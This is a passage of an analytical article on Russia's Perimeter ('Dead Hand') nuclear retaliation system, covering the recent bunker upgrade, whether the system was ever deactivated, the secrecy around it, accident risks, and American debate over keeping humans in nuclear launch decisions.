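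The Dossier Center also found a photograph of a poster about the history of Military Unit 20003, which operates the site, and Podvig published a translation of the poster. The table combines the poster's early dates with later ones from the procurement records and from articles by Russian officers. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026) summarizes those articles.

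| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1975–1980 | Designers propose a command post with "absolute" protection and begin looking for a site | Unit 20003 poster |
| 1981 | Planning starts for "Grot", a backup central command post for the Strategic Rocket Forces; surveyors test the rock | Unit 20003 poster |
| 1982 | Construction begins | Unit 20003 poster |
| Mid-2000s | Viktor Khalin, a retired major general, returns to lead work on a new control component for Perimeter | Khodorkovsky |
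| 2018 | The defence ministry starts placing thousands of orders | Danwatch |
| 2020–2021 | Purchases peak | The Insider |
| 2022 | Khalin writes of work at the site to put Perimeter's automation system on experimental combat duty | The Insider |
| 2023 | The site goes on combat duty after years of trial operation, according to Colonel Y. Andreyev | The Insider |

The rock tests help explain why the designers chose this mountain. An attack would probably destroy any antenna on the surface, so the designers wanted to bury the antennas deep underground. Buried antennas work only if radio waves can pass through the rock, and according to the poster, Kosvinsky Kamen has unique "radio transparency".

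Podvig describes Object 1335, which is not Perimeter itself, as only one of many reserve command posts, some of them airborne. For example, according to a 2016 book cited in the Interfax report on Yesin, three Il-86VKP aircraft would have carried the supreme commander, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff in a crisis. Each plane could trail an antenna 8 kilometres long and transmit launch orders even if every underground command post had been destroyed.

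### Reactivation or upgrade

Danwatch presented its findings as showing that a doomsday system was being reactivated. It wrote that military analysts had believed for decades that Object 1335 was dormant. Jeffrey Lewis, a nuclear security expert at Stanford University, told its reporters that the Russians were "probably putting the Dead Hand back into operation". He called this the simplest explanation for so much construction.

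Podvig disagreed within days, telling The Insider that "nothing was ever deactivated." On his website he accepted that Russia had recently completed a significant upgrade of the bunker, but he saw no sign that it had changed the basic principles of the command system. He disclosed that the Dossier Center had quoted him in its story, and noted that this story was the only one of the three to avoid the language of reactivation.

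Podvig has much the better case on whether Russia ever switched the system off. The main evidence for a shutdown is Timoshenko's claim about 1995, which is weak. Yesin called the system functional in 2018, when the big orders were only beginning and five years before Andreyev's date for combat duty. According to the poster, work on Object 1335 has continued under successive government decisions since 1982. Not every Western analyst thought the site was dormant, either. A reader commenting on Podvig's 2006 post quoted an article in which Blair argued that Kosvinsky had restored Russia's confidence in its ability to retaliate after the older radio stations near Moscow became vulnerable.

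If Andreyev is right, something went on duty in 2023, but it could have been new equipment replacing old. His account also differs slightly from Khalin's. In 2022 Khalin was still writing about preparing for experimental duty, whereas Andreyev described years of trial operation before 2023. Khalin may have been referring to Perimeter's control system and Andreyev to the bunker as a whole. The bunker may also have been out of use for part of the rebuilding, but other command posts could have taken over its role.

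The investigation also prompted debate about Russia's motives. *Afsløring af dommedagsplan* (Christensen, 2026), an article in the Danish tabloid *B.T.*, carried an expert's verdict that "Putin is paranoid" in its headline. Podvig had already rejected this reading because any nuclear power needs a command system that can survive an attack. Tom Røseth, a Norwegian intelligence specialist, connected the upgrade to the American use of bunker-busting bombs against Iran. But that attack took place in 2025, after the last purchases in the records, so it cannot explain the construction documented there. The idea of an indestructible command post in the Urals is also decades older than Putin's presidency.

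Podvig's other claim, that the principles of the system have not changed, is harder to assess. Orders for steel, cable and ventilation would look the same whether an officer or a computer controlled the last step. The procurement records are good evidence that Russia enlarged the bunker, but almost no evidence of the rules for launching missiles from it. The most relevant new evidence about those rules is a few words by Khalin.

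### Khalin's "automatic mode"

Khalin, who helped to develop Perimeter and later returned to work on its new control component, wrote about the system in *Veteran Missileman*, a Russian military newspaper. According to Khodorkovsky, Khalin wrote that Russia's leaders now had virtually reliable technical means of retaliating in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. In Russian usage, "automated" means semi-automatic, with a person still deciding. The automatic mode would need no further human decision once the leaders had activated the system. In 2026 Khalin again wrote of a "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike".

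He should know what the equipment can do, though he also has an interest in praising a project he led. He was writing in a Russian newspaper for former missile officers, so he was probably not trying to frighten foreign governments, and his claim deserves more weight than Medvedev's joke. But he was describing technical means, and did not say that the leaders had chosen the automatic mode or in what circumstances they would.

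The Kremlin did not answer the investigators' questions, but the Russian government's newspaper, *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, reported the findings the next day in an article that went well beyond Khalin. Esina (2026), in *Россия модернизировала систему ответного ядерного удара "Периметр"*, wrote that an autonomous control system based on artificial intelligence decides whether to launch the command missiles, and that it can act without an order from the defence ministry. She also described a timer that the leaders could start after a warning of attack, much like the plan Soviet planners had rejected.

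This does not amount to official confirmation. Esina gave no source for these claims, and she called Valery Yarynich "Vladimir Yarynin". A state newspaper also has an interest in portraying retaliation as unstoppable, and Esina wrote that, because of Perimeter, nobody even thinks of a nuclear attack on Russia.

Podvig replied to Khalin that the automatic capability was not entirely new because it "existed back in the 1980s as well". This is hard to reconcile with his statements in 2006, when he published Belyakov's memorandum. He wrote then that the Soviet Union had never built an automatic doomsday machine, and he told a reader that Perimeter "did not and does not have" an automatic response.

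The difference is partly one of terms. In 2006 Podvig was describing Perimeter as a communication channel, which carries an order but does not originate one, while in 2026 he was describing the whole command system. After the preliminary command, instruments can check the remaining conditions, so the system could in principle run without an officer's decision. Podvig also doubts that this decision matters much if the officer is only following a red light.

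But the fact that a machine could follow a procedure does not show that anyone built one to do so. Podvig did not cite a document or a witness for the capability in the 1980s. He cites the Belyakov memorandum as evidence that the automatic mode was not in use. The memorandum refers to a proposal "to create" an automatic system, which suggests that at least part of it had not yet been built in 1985. Korobushin and Kataev did describe such equipment, so Podvig's position in 2026 is closer to theirs than his position in 2006 was.

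Another possibility, which the 2001 chapter presents only as a guess, is that the guaranteed launch feature dropped from Perimeter may have become one of the functions reserved for a superhardened command centre. The chapter placed that centre inside Yamantau, a different mountain in the Urals. If it was right about the function but wrong about the mountain, Object 1335 would be a natural place for the capability that Khalin describes, and that capability could have been part of the bunker's plans long before the recent upgrade.

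## Why it was kept secret, and whether it made war less likely

Strategists had worked out the logic of automatic retaliation long before outsiders heard of Perimeter. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009), a Wired article based mainly on Yarynich, traces the idea to a February 1950 radio broadcast in which the physicist Leo Szilard described hydrogen bombs that could cover the world in radioactive dust. A country facing defeat might stop an invader by threatening to set them off.

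Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, gave the idea its best-known form in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). His imaginary Doomsday Machine was a computer wired to sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the machine would destroy all human life. Kahn thought it would be frightening, impossible to talk out of retaliating and easy for an enemy to understand. He rejected it because nobody could control it, and a single failure would kill everyone.

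A threat of retaliation deters only an enemy who knows about it. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet ambassador reveals a doomsday machine when American bombers are already on their way, and says his government had planned to announce it on Monday. Perimeter is much less extreme, since it would launch existing missiles and probably only on an officer's order, but the same problem applies. In the 1980s hardly anyone in Washington seems to have known what the system was for. George Shultz, secretary of state for most of Reagan's presidency, told Thompson he had never heard of it.

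### Explanations for the secrecy

The simplest explanation for the secrecy is habit. The Soviet military hid Perimeter even from Yuli Kvitsinsky, the country's lead arms negotiator. Podvig notes that Moscow never tried to explain any of its nuclear command procedures to the United States, including those that might have reassured Americans, such as waiting for explosions before launching. Silence about Perimeter fits that pattern. But some officials saw a reason for disclosure, since the plan in Belyakov's memorandum included notifying the adversary.

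Thompson also mentions a fear that the United States would find a way to disable the system. This fear was reasonable. In a 2007 Slate article, Ron Rosenbaum quotes Blair as saying that American targeting officers regarded the Kosvinsky bunker as the "crown jewel" of Russia's wartime command system. Blair suggested that its completion might explain American interest in a new bunker-busting bomb. But Moscow could have announced that a backup existed without revealing its locations, frequencies or codes, so the fear is a better explanation for hiding those details than for hiding the system itself.

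Thompson favors the explanation that the system was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders, which he attributes to Yarynich and to Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official. If radar picked up something ambiguous, such as a flock of geese, the leaders could switch Perimeter on and wait, rather than launch at once for fear of losing the chance. Zheleznyakov said the purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists". Only a few people in Moscow needed to know about the system for it to do this.

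This explains why secrecy did little harm to the system's purpose, but not what Moscow gained from secrecy. Announcing Perimeter could have deterred the Americans and calmed the Soviet leaders, so the reason for keeping quiet still has to be habit or fear. The only evidence for this explanation is also what two men said about 25 years later, and one of them had helped build the system. Around 1970, well before the crisis years that Thompson describes, Soviet planners had already chosen to ride out an attack before retaliating. Perimeter probably did encourage restraint, but it is less clear that this was its original purpose.

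Podvig doubts that disclosure would have worked. The Soviet Union's 1982 pledge not to use nuclear weapons first met considerable scepticism, and Americans had interpreted its missile program of the 1970s as an attempt to gain a first-strike capability. The comparison is imperfect, because a pledge concerns intentions, while American analysts could watch command missiles fly. Moscow could have made the relay believable by announcing a test in advance, but it would have had more trouble proving that a person or a machine would give the order after the leaders were dead.

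By 2009 Yarynich wanted Russia to publicize the system so that it could deter future enemies as well. There is little sign that knowing about it has changed American plans. Lowther and McGiffin write in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019) that after learning of Perimeter the United States used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not directly target Soviet leaders, but they don't say when it did so. As late as 2003, Blair wrote that American planners' top two targets in Russia were the bunkers at Yamantau and Kosvinsky.

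### A worked model of waiting

Some invented numbers show how the restraint argument works. A leader receives an alarm and thinks there is a probability p that it is false. If the attack is real, waiting gives up D, the value of the retaliation lost by not launching immediately. If the alarm is false, launching costs C, the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake. The expected loss from waiting is (1 − p)D and the expected loss from launching is pC, so the leader launches only if

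p < D/(D + C).

Suppose full retaliation is worth 1 and C is 9, so that starting a war by mistake is nine times as bad as failing to retaliate. Suppose also that without a backup, the order to retaliate has a 10 percent chance of getting through after a first strike. Waiting then loses 0.9. A backup that raises the chance to 70 percent reduces that loss to 0.3.

| Illustrative case | D | Launch if the chance of a false alarm is below | Expected loss from launching when p = 5% | Expected loss from waiting when p = 5% | Choice when p = 5% |
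|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backup | 0.9 | about 9% | 0.45 | 0.86 | Launch |
| Backup | 0.3 | about 3% | 0.45 | 0.29 | Wait |

With the backup, the leader should launch only if the chance of a false alarm is below about 3 percent, compared with about 9 percent without it. A higher C lowers both thresholds, but the threshold with the backup stays about a third of the one without it. At C = 99, for example, they are 0.3 and 0.9 percent. The backup would prevent few mistaken launches if leaders were already so afraid of a mistake that they would always wait for explosions. Podvig's account of Soviet procedure suggests that Soviet leaders were close to doing so.

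An enemy who doesn't know about the backup still thinks that a decapitating strike has a 90 percent chance of preventing retaliation. If that enemy would accept a 10 percent risk of retaliation but not a 70 percent risk, it will attack. A secret backup can therefore reduce the chance of a mistaken Soviet launch without reducing the chance of a deliberate American attack. Announcing the backup could reduce both, if the enemy believed the announcement.

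The most doubtful assumption in the model is that the backup never launches by mistake. Podvig says the threshold for sending the preliminary command is "not prohibitively high", because the command is not a launch order. Leaders might therefore switch the backup on for alarms that would never have made them launch. Suppose a leader without a backup would launch on one false alarm in 100. With a backup, the leader never launches on a false alarm but switches the backup on for 20 in 100. If the backup launches by mistake in more than one of every 20 activations, it causes more accidental wars than it prevents.

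The leader also has to trust the backup, and Kalashnikov's estimate that only 2 percent of Soviet missiles could be launched after an all-out attack would not have encouraged anyone to wait. The model leaves out any wish to destroy enemy missiles before they are launched, which would be a reason to fire early even with a perfect backup. It also leaves out what leaders might do before the alarm. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence policy magazine, calls the Soviet system fundamentally defensive but warns that a country could use automated nuclear systems for offensive aims. A leader who felt sure of retaliation might, for example, take more risks in a crisis.

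### The risk of accidents

Blair wrote in 1993 that nobody could know the risk of an accidental launch but that it clearly rose in a nuclear crisis. Perimeter's activation rules help explain why, since leaders are most likely to send the preliminary command in a crisis. Rosenbaum asked whether a single accidental or terrorist explosion could set the system off. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) acknowledged the safeguards but similarly warned that such a system could turn "a single accident into nuclear holocaust".

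A lone explosion could not do this in peacetime, but in a crisis the leaders might already have enabled the system. If a stray nuclear explosion and a communications failure each had a one in 1,000 chance of happening, and were independent, the chance of both would be one in a million. But an explosion in Moscow would probably also cut communications, so the chance of both would be close to one in 1,000.

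Communication lines can also fail without an explosion. Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel reported in *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (1997) that thieves looking for copper had damaged critical communications cables, severely disrupting some Russian nuclear weapons centres seven times in the autumn of 1996. They also reported that utility managers had cut off power to nuclear installations over unpaid bills, and that some equipment had switched to combat mode for no apparent reason. Losing contact with Moscow in those years was therefore weak evidence of an attack on the city.

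Blair wanted both countries to take their nuclear forces off alert, so that nobody could launch them within minutes. For missiles in silos, he and his colleagues proposed pinning open the switches that allow the engines to ignite. Maintenance crews would have to enter each silo and remove the pin before anyone could fire the missile remotely. Removing the warheads would take weeks to reverse. Both countries had taken similar steps in 1991, when President Bush took bombers and 450 silo missiles off alert within days and Gorbachev responded by deactivating more than 500 land-based missiles.

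Pinned switches would also stop Perimeter from launching silo missiles, which could receive the order but not take off. That would prevent an accidental launch, but it would also rule out retaliation from those silos, since crews could hardly remove the pins after an attack. Unless Russia first sent out more submarines and mobile missiles, it would have had to rely on the few already deployed. According to Blair and colleagues, in 1997 it usually had only two of its 26 missile submarines on patrol and no more than one or two mobile regiments dispersed in the field.

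The proposal also rested on the view that both countries relied on launch on warning, which Podvig disputes for the Soviet Union. The article opened with the events of 25 January 1995, when Russian radars detected a research rocket launched from Norway. Blair and colleagues wrote that President Yeltsin activated the nuclear suitcase and conferred with advisers. Yeltsin said much the same, but Podvig found that no disinterested, knowledgeable source had confirmed this account. Some evidence suggests that officials showed Yeltsin the next day how the suitcase worked.

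### The American answer

According to Blair, the United States delegated launch authority to commanders from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s. Thompson says that it also kept a command post known as Looking Glass in the air at all times from 1961 to 1990, with a crew that could order a launch if an attack destroyed the command centres on the ground.

These commanders did not have to wait for anything like the preliminary command, so the American arrangement, unlike the Soviet one, could survive a surprise attack that killed the president before anyone had reacted. But the United States accepted the risk that one of several commanders might misread a situation or abuse the authority at any time. Blair thought this dangerous too and wanted Washington to revoke the delegation.

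Thompson contrasts Soviet secrecy with American openness, since the United States told the Soviets about its airborne crews. But the United States was not open about everything, because Blair could only presume in 1993 that the delegation of authority was still in effect. It also risked less by disclosing its Looking Glass aircraft, since an enemy would still have to find them, whereas a command missile sits in a fixed silo. This difference makes the Soviet fear of disclosure easier to understand, at least for the early command missiles.

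In 2019 Lowther and McGiffin suggested that the United States might need its own "dead hand", based on artificial intelligence, because new Russian and Chinese weapons were reducing the time a president would have to respond. The president would choose responses in advance, and the system would detect an attack, select one of them and order it. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that they had exaggerated the threat, since hypersonic gliders are slower than ballistic missiles over long distances, and that AI should help people decide but never decide for them. According to CSIS, a Washington think tank, the director of the Pentagon's AI centre was also sceptical. Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, answered that AI had been only one of four options. Official positions have since moved against the idea. In *FY2025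 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of an annual defence act, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft that would ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, though not from choosing targets. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, November 2026) reports an understanding between the American and Chinese presidents that covers military AI more broadly, as described by the US treasury secretary.

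### How much a person in the bunker protects

Yarynich argued that the officers in the bunker were a safeguard against accidents because they could always refuse to launch. Thompson objected that a soldier with a checklist, cut off underground and surrounded by evidence that the country had been destroyed, would probably launch. Podvig worries more about the automated assessment of early-warning data and the decision to send the preliminary command, and thinks the debate should focus there instead. He argues that having people involved in those steps may make no difference if they simply follow their instruments.

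His best evidence is the American false alarms of June 1980, which Podvig (2023) reconstructs in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*. On 3 June, a faulty 47-cent computer chip put false numbers on the screens of several command centres. At 2:25 in the morning, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two incoming missiles, then 200. Two minutes later, the command's duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Officers could see satellite and radar data that showed no attack, and NORAD, the main warning centre, repeatedly reported that there was none. The Pentagon's command centre still called a high-level threat conference at 2:49, and a command aircraft took off in the Pacific. The error recurred three days later, and Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft again.

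Nobody came close to launching a missile, and the crews could switch their engines off, so the episode is weak evidence of how an officer would behave when asked to start a nuclear war. It is stronger evidence about the earlier steps that worry Podvig, because the officers kept following procedures after they had good reason to think the numbers were wrong.

A more reassuring case was a Soviet malfunction in the mid-1970s that sent about thirty command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces an automatic order to go on combat alert. All but one recognized it as a mistake. Yarynich, who described the incident, called the order a "preliminary command", as did Podvig in 2026. But Podvig had explained in 2025 that the order only raised the alert level and did not enable a launch.

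The officers who ignored that order received it in peacetime, with no sign of an attack. Officers in a reserve post would be judging a launch order after explosions and a loss of contact, when obeying would seem much more reasonable. Only one centre obeyed, but if the leaders had authorized several reserve posts, a mistake at any one of them could be enough to send the launch order.

The satellite alarm of September 1983, which Stanislav Petrov judged to be false, is the usual example of a person correcting a machine. Equipment checks had found no fault, but Petrov saw that the visual images did not confirm any launches. He also thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, and he knew the satellite system, which had formally entered service only nine months earlier, was unreliable. Investigators later found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

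Podvig accepts Petrov's account and thinks he made the right call, but doubts that he prevented a war. The computer's alarm appears to have gone automatically up to the General Staff, which received false alarms fairly regularly. Several command centres above Petrov's would have assessed it, and Podvig thinks they would probably have recognized the error without him. Petrov was also judging a warning and had no authority to launch, so little can be inferred from his example about how an officer in the bunker would act.

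Distrust of warning systems can be useful. Soviet operators knew that theirs often failed, so they were slow to believe an alarm. Officers with better equipment would see fewer false alarms but might be more likely to believe the ones they did see.

Russia may no longer wait for nuclear explosions before it retaliates. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine allows the use of nuclear weapons on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are heading for Russia or its allies, and a 2024 revision extended this to massive attacks by aircraft and other aerospace weapons. Podvig thinks the wording may be meant to keep an attacker guessing. But if a Russian leader did launch on warning, the order would go out before Perimeter's explosion sensors had anything to detect.
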